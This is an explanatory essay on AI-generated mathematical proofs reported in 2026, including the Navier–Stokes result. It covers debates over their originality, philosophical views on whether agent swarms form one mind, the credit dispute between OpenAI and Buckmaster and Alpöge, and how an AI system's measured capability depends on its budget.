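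The proof used established tools from number theory, a subject with no obvious connection to the problem. According to vzocca, the nine mathematicians who checked it identified one step as new. Earlier work had kept the underlying number system fixed, but the model let the system's degree, a measure of its complexity, grow without limit. The number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted by Physics World, said that the proof showed models can have "original ingenious ideas". Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the proof innovative and reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days. Thomas Bloom, also one of the nine, was more reserved. He thought the proof taught mathematicians something but brought no powerful new geometric tools.

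One of OpenAI's ten August results extended a theorem that Henry Yuen proved in 2016. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the new proof starts where his paper stopped and gets further with techniques that experts in other fields probably know. GPT-5.5 hadn't made much progress when Yuen gave it the same problem a month earlier. Both models could presumably draw on his paper, so having the right starting point was not enough to solve the problem.

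Opinions differ more about the October zeta-function result. Leech and colleagues quote one reader who found "nothing much" original in it, and the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But the number theorist Frank Calegari called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis). Both assessments could be right, since a theorem can be surprising even if its proof combines known methods.

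The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring what an existing style of thinking allows, and changing that style so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible. Most of the favourable verdicts above describe combination, and a few describe exploration.

Gowers would be convinced by something closer to the last kind. His example is the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain *n*-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction if no three may lie on a line. The grid has 3ⁿ points, and for decades mathematicians could prove only upper limits close to 3ⁿ. In 2016 a short argument of a different kind reduced the limit to about 2.756ⁿ, and other mathematicians quickly found more uses for the method. The best candidate for a comparable idea since Gowers wrote may be the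 chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof, but it isn't clear whether Claude or Levent Alpöge thought of it.

Hindsight biases verdicts of this sort. Gowers describes experts who were amazed by a result, then read it and decided that a suitable expert could have found the proof with the right small hint. That may be true, but people lacked that hint, and even a small hint may contain the information that mattered.

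Some mathematicians think originality is the wrong thing to look for in a proof. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, regards human understanding as the real product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs as its residue. By that standard, even a highly original proof achieves little until people understand it.

### Why the process matters if the answer is right

Lean accepts a correct proof whatever process produced it, but Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives a reason to ask whether that process was search or insight. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every turn of every possible conversation of a fixed length, such as an hour. In a typed conversation, nobody could distinguish it from an intelligent person, yet it only looks up each reply, and the intelligence on display belongs to the people who wrote the replies. Block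 concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

A mathematical version would store a proof of every provable statement up to a certain length. Lean would accept every answer, but the machine would do no mathematics.

Nobody could build either machine, because the table would need far more entries than the observable universe has atoms. So when a model proves many theorems that nobody had proved before, we can be confident that it isn't simply looking up the proofs. But partial lookup is common. A model that has memorised a published proof can reproduce it perfectly and still fail to prove the theorem when one condition is changed.

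Block's example doesn't show that search is unintelligent, although it is sometimes used against AI in general. His machine never compares two ideas or detects a mistake. Agents that propose, test and revise lemmas do something quite different, even if they need thousands of tries.

### Counting the minds in a group

Whether the search was intelligent is a separate question from whose intelligence it was. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways to frame an AI "self", including the model's weights (its internal numbers), a single running instance, a character and a collective. The table applies four common criteria to the group of 10,000 agents that OpenAI describes.

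| What would make the agents one mind | Verdict on the Navier–Stokes group |
|---|---|
| The same weights | one, apart from the change of model partway through |
| The same context, meaning the text each agent is working from | about 10,000 |
| The same goals | one, if no agent cares which of them finds the proof |
| Close integration of information | many, with loose connections |

#### Weights and context

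The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a chatbot user talks to a virtual entity tied to one conversation and its memory, not to the model itself. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with a shopping cart on Amazon's website. Many machines around the world may keep track of the cart, but it is still one cart, and other customers have their own. If each agent in the group is like one conversation, there were roughly 10,000 of these entities.

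In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe how a language model stores numbers as it processes each token. Later steps can use these numbers, which can include something like a plan. When Claude had to write a second line to rhyme with "grab it", its internal activity represented "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of the line, and the stored numbers carried this plan forward until the rhyme.

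A different model can't use those numbers. It has to process the text again and compute its own, and it may produce another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that if the model changes during a conversation, a new mind replaces the old one. Chalmers thinks the same entity can continue, because it belongs to the conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) likewise argues that a character can persist when several models produce it. Suppose the Navier–Stokes agents kept their notes and messages when OpenAI changed their model. Beckmann and Butlin's view then implies that every mind in the group was replaced, whereas Chalmers's implies that none were.

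Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, doubts that anything in a chatbot persists from one step to the next in the way a mind would have to. He argues that the transcript connects the steps too weakly.

Beckmann and Butlin also consider a view on which the whole group is one mind. Training gives a model a stable character, such as the helpful assistant, and the machinery behind that character operates wherever the model runs. This machinery may be the mind, with each agent as one of its branches. One problem is that the branches can disagree. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite, so on this view one mind may have believed both. Beckmann and Butlin don't find this absurd. A person believes different things at different times because their experiences differ, and the branches of one mind might believe different things at the same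 time for the same reason.

#### Goals

Legal scholars need a way of counting agents that tells a court whom to hold responsible. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose counting by goals and illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law must treat the twins as two agents. But if each is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty keeps misbehaving, so the law must treat them as one.

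Agents that want the problem solved, and don't mind who solves it, are like the second pair of twins. The rival agents on EinsteinArena are more like the first, because each owner wants a place on the leaderboard. But agents with the same prompt don't necessarily have the same goals. Some might care about finding the proof themselves, and we can't tell from their messages alone. Arbel and colleagues list swarms among the hardest cases for this reason.

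#### Integration

An agent is far more closely connected to its own past than to other agents. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Beckmann and Butlin calculate that 100 earlier tokens influence the next one through 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers, or about 8 million numbers in total. The agents in the Navier–Stokes group sent each other one message for every 48,000 tokens they wrote.

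A message also omits most of what its sender had stored. If one agent sends the first half of a rhyme, the receiver gets the words but not the plan for the ending. By this criterion, the group was much more like a team of people writing to each other than like one brain.

### When a group has a view of its own

A group may act as a unit even if it isn't one mind, as Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011). According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), List requires an agent to have states that represent how the world is, states that represent how it wants the world to be, and the ability to act on them. A company can meet these conditions without having feelings.

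List and Pettit's best argument comes from voting. Suppose three agents review a proof that is correct exactly when both of its lemmas are correct.

| | Lemma 1 correct? | Lemma 2 correct? | Proof correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both lemmas and rejects the proof. To avoid contradicting itself, the group needs another procedure. It could vote only on the lemmas and accept whatever follows, but then it would accept a proof that two of its three members reject. List and Pettit take this as evidence that a group can have views that are not just the sum of its members' views. Their opponents, according to the same typology, hold that only the members really act, and that "group agency" is just a way of describing their combined actions.

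Lean would resolve the disagreement about the lemmas, but it can't determine which approach a group should abandon, so agents need some procedure for such decisions. In the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI's staff and Codex made some of the larger decisions, such as which findings to pass between groups, so if there was a group agent, it may have included the staff.

Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) describes how a group can think, leaving aside who the thinker is. Hutchins studied the navigation team of a US Navy ship. Some sailors measured the directions of landmarks, another recorded the measurements, and another plotted them on a chart to find the ship's position. The team and its instruments carried out a calculation that nobody performed alone. Hutchins argued that such a system has cognitive abilities of its own, which an observer would miss by testing only the sailors. *Just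 aware enough* (2026) makes a similar point about drones, since testing them one at a time reveals little about a swarm. It also warns that treating every collection as one agent can hide important differences.

Hutchins also ran simulations in which simple networks interpreted the same evidence together. When they communicated heavily from the start, they settled on a shared interpretation too quickly and kept it even when the evidence favored another. Closer integration can therefore make a group more like a single mind but worse at finding the truth.

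### More minds or better ones

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two ways a system could far surpass people. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance is vastly better than any existing system's, and it does best on problems that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence is a mind that is at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter. It might solve problems that no number of lesser minds could, just as people do things that no number of chimpanzees could.

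Merton's account of genius suggests that a large enough group can replace an exceptional person. Bostrom's comparison suggests a limit to this, which is the case where *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero and more attempts don't help. Agents can overcome this limit by exchanging what they find if they can at least find the pieces of a proof, but someone still has to recognise them as such.

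The 2026 results show some of both kinds of strength, but they don't show that any system fully meets Bostrom's definitions. The Navier–Stokes group was very large, but its members also ran on an unusually capable model. A thousand times as many agents running on a 2023 model would probably not have found the proof. In October, single agents solved famous problems.

Bostrom expected that a collective could become a single mind if its parts were connected closely enough. Agents that exchange only text are far from that. But copies of one model, unlike mathematicians, could in principle exchange more than text. The numbers that one copy stores while reading and writing are in a form that another copy can use, so developers could let agents pass them directly. This would also share half-formed plans that never appear in a message. It would then be much harder to say where one agent stops and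 the next begins.

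## Who gets the credit

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic argued with OpenAI over what it had offered them, whose names belonged on the paper, and whether a company's model had learned from its customers' unpublished work. Nobody claimed credit on behalf of the 10,000 agents. Two mathematicians in Madrid who took no part in the argument may have had the best claim to the idea.

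### The layered method

In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and found signs that the Euler equations break down, or "blow up," there. Simulating a flow and then rigorously bounding the errors became the usual way to look for blow-ups. Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers in his 2021 doctoral dissertation. Quanta Magazine reports that by 2023 he and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, had proved that a version of the Euler equations can blow up under a messy outside force.

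They build the flow from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution with its own smooth force, and the sum of all the layers contains the singularity. But the sum of infinitely many smooth forces is not always smooth.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the force for layer *n* has strength aₙ and varies over distances of about 1/2ⁿ. Each differentiation multiplies its size by about 2ⁿ, so its *k*-th derivative has a size of about

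aₙ × 2^(kn)

If aₙ is 1/4ⁿ, the sum of the forces is finite, and so are its first derivatives. But the second derivatives of the individual forces all have size about 1, so their sum can be infinite. If aₙ shrinks much faster, for instance as 1/2^(n²), every derivative of the total stays finite and the force is smooth. The hard part is to weaken the forces that quickly and still get a blow-up.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed this, and the official prize problem requires a smooth force. Both AI-assisted teams appear to have supplied the missing step, Buckmaster and Alpöge for Euler and OpenAI for Navier–Stokes. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. He may think so because they left the approach that nearly everyone else was using and turned a famous open question into a fairly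 definite problem that someone could try to solve. Martínez-Zoroa said, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves."

It is harder to judge how closely OpenAI's proof follows them. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the proof's strategy "closely related" to one that the pair and a third mathematician, Fan Zheng, suggested. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* says OpenAI used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. According to Axios, Sam Altman wrote that the two teams' approaches "appear to be different". OpenAI's proof does centre on a single shrinking vortex instead of an infinite stack of layers. Still, these statements conflict less than they seem to, because two proofs can share a strategy and differ in almost every calculation.

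The first version of OpenAI's paper didn't cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Riehl (2026), a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that OpenAI replaced it on the day of the announcement with a version one page longer that cited them. Only a month earlier, the company had acknowledged concerns about attribution in a statement on its responsibility to mathematicians, according to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever*. The missing citations are weak evidence of what the agents used, since the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, where the papers were available.

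### A rumour and two phone calls

Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent most of a year trying to replace the messy force with a smooth one. Buckmaster describes this as a private collaboration that involved no agreement with either man's employer. They used several models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In mid-August they obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and by August 22 Lean had accepted the proof. Buckmaster called the first version that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". They then began rewriting it so that people could follow it.

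While they were rewriting, a garbled account of their work reached OpenAI, which began its own run on September 1. Buckmaster says he wrote to a mathematician at the company two days later, explaining that the rumour was probably about him, that the work was personal and that he would publish soon. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that Alpöge had also contacted an OpenAI employee that week, and that Alpöge's posts on X made the project look at least partly like Anthropic's.

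OpenAI finished its Lean check on Sunday, September 6, and Bubeck approached the pair that day, believing that they too had solved Navier–Stokes. "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan," he wrote to Alpöge. He says he learned only on a call with Buckmaster that the pair had solved Euler. The two sides then discussed what to do, and TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* sets out their conflicting accounts.

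| Point in dispute | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| The offers | The pair could publish Euler one day before OpenAI published Navier–Stokes, or Buckmaster alone could write up OpenAI's proof. | The pair could go first, and Buckmaster could be lead author of a rewrite of OpenAI's proof. |
| Alpöge's name | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. | Bubeck thought an Anthropic employee shouldn't author OpenAI's work, but never asked to remove Alpöge from his own. |
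| The remark about ruining a career | It was a threat, made after Buckmaster said he would go public. | It was a very poor choice of words, which Bubeck retracted at once and has apologised for. |
| Human input | Bubeck first said there had been very little, but a whole team turned out to be involved. | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't contribute to the mathematics. |

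The two accounts of Alpöge's authorship may be compatible. Buckmaster says he was offered a paper about OpenAI's proof, and Bubeck agrees that he didn't want Alpöge as an author of that paper. Bubeck adds that the pair had used internal Anthropic models, so he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic. The offer itself seems odd, because Buckmaster would have been lead author of a paper about a proof he had neither found nor seen. It may have been generous, but it made authorship a matter of negotiation, when readers take it as a record of who did the work.

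Buckmaster declined. He and Alpöge released their results just before midnight on September 7, earlier than they had planned, and Buckmaster apologised that the Euler paper "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI published about 12 hours later. It recognised the pair's priority for the Euler result with an outside force and claimed the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

### Whether the drafts reached the model

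Buckmaster says he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. On the call he asked whether OpenAI's model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. He was told that it didn't look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. He has written that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data and is "not accusing anyone of anything".

OpenAI's answer on training changed within two days. On September 8, it first said that it had not accessed any specific user data to solve the problem. It added that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. On the evening of September 9, OpenAI went further in a statement to The New York Times, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. The company ruled out any effect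 on the system, even through training, from what Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months. Awan reports that OpenAI later added this to its own account, so it is the company's current position.

The denial goes back two months from September 9, to early July, so it covers the August breakthrough, the part most worth copying. It doesn't cover the earlier months of the project, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts. These limits may just reflect what OpenAI had checked by that evening.

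According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI may train on what people type into personal accounts unless they opt out, but excludes business accounts by default. Knowing which kind of account the pair used would therefore help establish whether OpenAI could have trained on their drafts. TNW says the agents' logs could also help.

Buckmaster was suspicious mainly because of the route OpenAI's proof took. Hardly anyone else was trying to reach the prize through a smooth outside force, and OpenAI's proof, which used one, arrived days after the rumour. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because OpenAI says its groups covered all four official statements, including the two that allow a force, and the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were public. OpenAI's agents also solved the Euler problem without any force, which the pair had not done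 at the time, so the agents can't simply have copied that result. On the available evidence, the private drafts probably played no part, though OpenAI admits that the rumour did.

### Five things called credit

Part of the dispute comes from using one word for several things. The table applies five meanings of "credit" to the September proof.

| Credit for | What earns it | Best claim in this case |
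|---|---|---|
| Priority | making a correct result public first | OpenAI for Navier–Stokes with a force |
| The idea | supplying the strategy | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, with Zheng |
| Labour | doing the work | the agents, and the people who built and ran them |
| Responsibility | answering for errors and omissions | OpenAI, as the named author |
| The prize | meeting the prize-giver's rules | undecided |

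The first person to make a discovery usually gets the most fame, although they may be first by only a few days. The philosopher Michael Strevens defended this custom in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argued that a second discovery of the same thing adds little, so rewarding only the first encourages researchers to spread out over different approaches.

The September events show a drawback of that rule when one competitor can start thousands of agents in an afternoon. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a checked proof and wanted to spend a few more weeks making it readable. Once word got out, waiting became risky, so they published a text they were ashamed of. Other mathematicians might reasonably decide to tell nobody what they are working on, which would hurt a field that depends on people talking.

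People compete less for responsibility than for credit. If a proof contains an error, somebody has to repair or withdraw it, and if it leaves out a citation, somebody has to add it. A language model can draft the correction, but readers need a person or an organisation they can hold responsible for it.

### Who may sign, and who may win

Publishers based their rules on responsibility. In January 2023, after several papers had listed ChatGPT as an author, *Nature* ruled this out because an author must be accountable for the work and an AI tool can't be. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, took the same position a few weeks later. arXiv, the server where mathematicians post most of their preprints, also told researchers not to list language tools as authors, and to accept full responsibility for a paper's contents, however they had produced them.

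The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) says that credit, as well as responsibility, belongs to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". More than 2,600 people have signed the declaration, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It also asks authors to actively look for the earlier work behind an AI-assisted result, because models are bad at citing it, and to say so in the paper if they can't trace the sources properly.

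Under these rules, a person can sign a proof that a model found almost alone, as long as that person discloses the model's use and takes responsibility for the result. The author line then shows whom to contact about a mistake but very little about who had the ideas. It never showed much about that in mathematics, where authors usually appear in alphabetical order. Alpöge's note on the Riemann hypothesis identifies particular steps that Claude proposed, which is more informative than any list of authors could be.

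The declaration places responsibility on "the human authors", which is hard to apply to OpenAI's September paper because its author is a company. A company can correct and withdraw papers, as OpenAI did in October, so somebody does answer for the result. But readers can't tell from the company's name which people understood the argument well enough to vouch for it.

Another objection is that the declaration can't deliver the credit it promises. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman argues that credit for human contributions may be diluted anyway if AI proofs multiply faster than human ones, and none of the recommendations would prevent that. Better citation would help the people whose work a proof uses directly, but it would do little for the thousands of others whose papers a model was trained on, because nobody knows how to trace a proof back to them.

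#### The million dollars

OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize, and Altman says the company offered to suggest that Buckmaster and Alpöge should get it. The Clay Mathematics Institute decides who wins, and in mid-September it still listed the problem as unsolved. According to Popular AI, Clay will consider a solution only after it has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. The September proof therefore can't win before the autumn of 2028.

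Clay's original 2000 rules also asked its scientific advisers to consider whether a solution depended crucially on insights someone else had published earlier. The advisers could recommend mentioning that person in the citation or including them in the award. Under such a rule, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could share a prize for a theorem they didn't prove.

### Earlier work with many hands

The only Millennium Prize Clay has awarded led to a similar question. In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced the Ricci flow, which evens out the curvature of a shape much as heat spreads through a metal bar. He hoped to use it to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which shapes are really three-dimensional spheres. But the flow could develop singularities that he couldn't control. In 2002 and 2003, Grigori Perelman showed how to handle them.

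Clay offered the million dollars to Perelman alone in 2010. He refused it, partly because he considered Hamilton's contribution no smaller than his own, and his refusal has probably done as much for Hamilton's reputation as half the money would have. Like Hamilton, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa invented a method and got stuck on the last obstacle, but the work was finished by an AI system. An AI system has no reputation of its own to share as Perelman did, although its owners could speak up for the people whose method it used.

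Human authors forget citations too. In 2006 Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published a long account of Perelman's proof, then had to acknowledge that one argument in it came from notes by Bruce Kleiner and John Lott.

#### The Polymath projects

In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to help find a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem in the comments of his blog. Within 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 substantial comments and believed they had succeeded. They published under a shared pseudonym, D. H. J. Polymath, whose initials stand for the theorem.

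Gowers had proposed the pseudonym in advance, along with a link to the whole discussion. This settled authorship before anyone had a result to fight over. The pseudonym gave the group credit and the comments showed who had contributed what, whereas a single author line normally has to do both and does them badly.

Like "Polymath", "OpenAI" on the Navier–Stokes paper is a collective name. But the Polymath comments are public, so a young mathematician could show an employer a decisive comment on Gowers's blog. Because the agents' 2.7 million messages aren't public, nobody outside OpenAI can point to similar evidence for an employee who chose which findings to pass between the groups.

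#### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. Around 100 mathematicians classified them over several decades, in hundreds of papers that run to more than 10,000 pages. Mathematicians credit individual pieces to the people who proved them and credit Daniel Gorenstein with planning and coordinating much of the work, but they usually don't credit anyone with the whole classification.

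Responsibility was harder to divide among so many people. Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one large case rested on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages. Each author had answered for his own part, but for two decades it was unclear who was responsible for finishing the whole. A group of agents that builds a proof in Lean avoids this particular problem, because Lean doesn't accept the final theorem while a piece is missing.

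### Dividing credit by formula

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what several contributors earn together. If they join a project one at a time, each adds some amount to the total. That amount can depend on the order in which they join, so each contributor's share is the average of what it adds over every possible order. If there are only two contributors and both are necessary, each gets half.

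In an invented case, a proof depends on a model M, large-scale computing S and a prior method P. With all three, the chance of a proof is 1. With only M and P it is 0.4, with only M and S it is 0.2, and with any other combination it is 0.

| Order of arrival | M adds | S adds | P adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, S, P | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| M, P, S | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| S, M, P | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| S, P, M | 1 | 0 | 0 |
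| P, M, S | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| P, S, M | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

The model gets 43% of the credit, the scale 23% and the method 33% (the total is 99% because of rounding). Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets a few reasonable conditions. The shares must add up to the total, contributors who add the same amounts must get the same share, and a contributor who never adds anything must get nothing. Each contributor's credit for two projects taken together must also equal the sum of their credit for each one.

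The result is only as good as the numbers that go in, and most of them describe things that didn't happen. For the Navier–Stokes proof, the 0.4 would be the chance that a small group of agents finds the proof with the help of the earlier papers. Nobody has tried this. The shares change a good deal with the answer:

| Chance with M and P only | Share of M | Share of S | Share of P |
|---|---|---|---|
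| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

The 10,000 agents should get almost no credit if a small group would nearly always have succeeded, and as much credit as the model if a small group would always have failed.

The 0.2 is even harder to measure. It is the chance that a large group succeeds without Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method. Deleting their papers from the agents' library wouldn't be enough, because the model may have learned the method in training. OpenAI would have to train another model without those papers or anything that explains them, and run thousands of copies of it.

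Someone also has to decide who counts as a contributor. Suppose the method has two inventors, whose parts are useless without each other, and the table lists them separately. The method's share rises from 33% to 47%, although the proof hasn't changed. Or suppose the electricity supplier joins the original three contributors. Nothing works without power, so the supplier gets 30%, as much as the model and more than the method, which drops to 23%. Most people would leave the supplier out because it would have sold the same power to anyone. That is sensible, but it depends on our ideas about what people deserve, so the formula can't replace those ideas.

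### Achievements that nobody earned

Dividing credit assumes that somebody deserves it. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm question that assumption in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021). If a machine that learns causes harm that nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Danaher and Nyholm say the reverse can also happen, when a machine produces something valuable that no person can claim as an achievement. An outcome counts as a person's achievement only if it is valuable, the person put in effort, and the outcome came from what that person did.

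The August record on the zeta function comes close to their description. Jarred Sumner, who isn't a mathematician, mostly told Claude to keep going. The engineers who trained Claude didn't know the theorem, and the mathematicians whose papers Claude combined hadn't combined them. Each did something that mattered, but it would be strange to congratulate any of them on proving the theorem.

One reply is that the achievement belongs to the machine. In *Artificial Achievements*, the philosopher Phillip Kieval argues that the Go program AlphaGo achieved something when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He relies on Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015), which defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about a result. But Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise distinctively human capacities. Kieval accepts that a machine's achievements might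 therefore lack that kind of value, so his reply may credit the machine with an achievement that nobody has reason to admire.

Credit could also go to the engineers. Building a system that can prove such theorems is a difficult achievement, but it is different from proving the theorem. Defending OpenAI, Bubeck said that his team knew too little about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. If this is convincing evidence that nobody fed the agents a stolen idea, it also weakens the team's claim to have had the idea itself.

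A more hopeful reply is that people can go on achieving things whatever machines do. The philosopher Brett Karlan points out in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a fighter jet doesn't spoil the achievement of the fastest sprinter. The comparison works well for sport and chess, where the point is to play, but less well for research, because a theorem can be proved for the first time only once. Students can still prove a known theorem for practice, and Lei and Ren could still find a simpler argument for the Navier–Stokes result, but nobody else can now be the first to settle it. Karlan also worries about fields where AI takes over the task entirely.

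Nyholm and Danaher later co-wrote *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) with Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and others. They argue that people who let a language model write for them deserve less credit for good work than if they had written it themselves, but may deserve full blame for bad work, because they could have checked it. The Leiden Declaration gives humans both the credit and the responsibility. If the asymmetry holds for proofs, someone who signs a largely automated paper takes full responsibility for it but has earned only part of the credit.

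## What a result shows about AI capability

What an AI system can do depends partly on its budget, so capability is a curve rather than a single number. For a stated kind of problem and way of working, the curve gives the chance of success at each level of spending. Dividing up the credit for one proof doesn't show what the same system could do next.

Two hypothetical models are tested on the same 100 open problems. On each attempt, model A has an 80% chance of solving each of 50 problems and no chance on the rest. Model B has a 90% chance on each of 20 problems, a 0.5% chance on each of another 70, and no chance on the last 10. Lean checks every answer, so one successful attempt is enough to solve a problem.

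| Attempts at each problem | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 18 |
| 10 | 50 | 23 |
| 100 | 50 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 90 |

A does more than twice as well as B with one attempt at each problem, but B overtakes A after about 112 attempts and does nearly twice as well with a thousand. If B's attempts cost ten times as much as A's, a buyer would need enough money for 1,120 of A's attempts before B became the better choice.

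Whether AI agents or human experts score higher can depend on how much time they are given. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., METR, 2024) compared the two on research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

The Navier–Stokes proof is one imprecise point on such a curve, at about 130 billion tokens. A system with only a 5% chance of success at that budget could have produced it, and the public might never have heard about the failed attempts.

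### Three readings of a large result

A shortage of money was not the main obstacle to finding this proof, so OpenAI's spending does not fully explain the result. If it did, the same money should have worked with a weaker model or with people. Binder, who starts from estimates of the computation rather than public token prices, puts the cost of finding the proof at about $2.7 million. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, that would pay 27 mathematicians for one year, and mathematicians' work on the problem over 90 years had surely cost more. Sceptics who say the result overstates the AI's ability because OpenAI bought it are right on a narrower point, that the proof is poor evidence of what one agent could do for a few hundred dollars.

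The group's ability is a good description of what OpenAI could do in September, but other people needed more than money to use it. OpenAI had not released the model, and a buyer would also have needed staff to run the search and a way to recognise a correct proof. In fields where nobody can check answers cheaply, a large budget may produce only many plausible mistakes. These limits weaken the argument that the group's ability is the one that matters because anyone with the money can use it.

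On the third reading, the proof is an early sign of what a single agent will soon do cheaply. The much smaller budgets of the October results support this, although they were for different problems. How soon depends on how quickly the cost falls. Getting from $6.5 million to $650 takes about 13.3 halvings, which is a little over three years if the cost halves every 3 months, but more than 15 years if it halves every 14 months. Both rates have a precedent in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), although it measured efficiency at choosing experiments rather than the price of proofs.

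### Who should use which reading

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one attempt at an answer and has no checker to test it. For that person, a result from 10,000 agents is almost no evidence of whether the next answer will be right, and the sceptical reading is the safest.

An economist should care about the cost of a usable result, whether it comes from one agent or many. If each attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *v*, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, the average cost is

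(c + v) / p

One of B's harder problems has a *p* of 1 in 200. If an attempt costs $5 and an expert charges $50 to check it, a solution costs $11,000 on average, including $10,000 for checking. Checking can cost more than solving even after the search is over. Binder estimates an average of $110 to solve a problem, from nine cases with data, and $940 to write a proof in Lean, from 49 cases. The two sets of problems differ, so the comparison is rough.

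People who assess dangerous capabilities have to consider the best-funded attacker who could plausibly get the model. If the model has a 1 in 200 chance of writing a working cyberattack on each attempt, a test with ten attempts will find nothing 95% of the time, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will succeed more than 99% of the time. The attacker also needs a way to check which attempts work. Testing a program that is meant to break into a computer may take seconds. An attacker who wants a biological weapon can't run 1,000 laboratory trials so easily, so repeated attempts help that attacker less.

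These assessors also need the third reading, because a company can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, even if someone finds a cheaper way to use them.

### How evaluators treat the budget

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports "time horizons". Its staff give agents tasks, mostly in software, and record how long human experts need for each one. They fit a curve to the agents' success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, but the 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

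These times are how long people take, and the agent may finish much sooner. In METR's 2025 paper, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. The horizon therefore measures what an agent can do on a fairly small budget, and the agent might have done better with a budget equal to the expert's fee.

Some benchmark organisers publish the cost of each task next to the score. The ARC Prize Foundation does this for its ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must find the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares. A fair description of OpenAI's o3 had to include two scores, because in December 2024 it got 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much computing.

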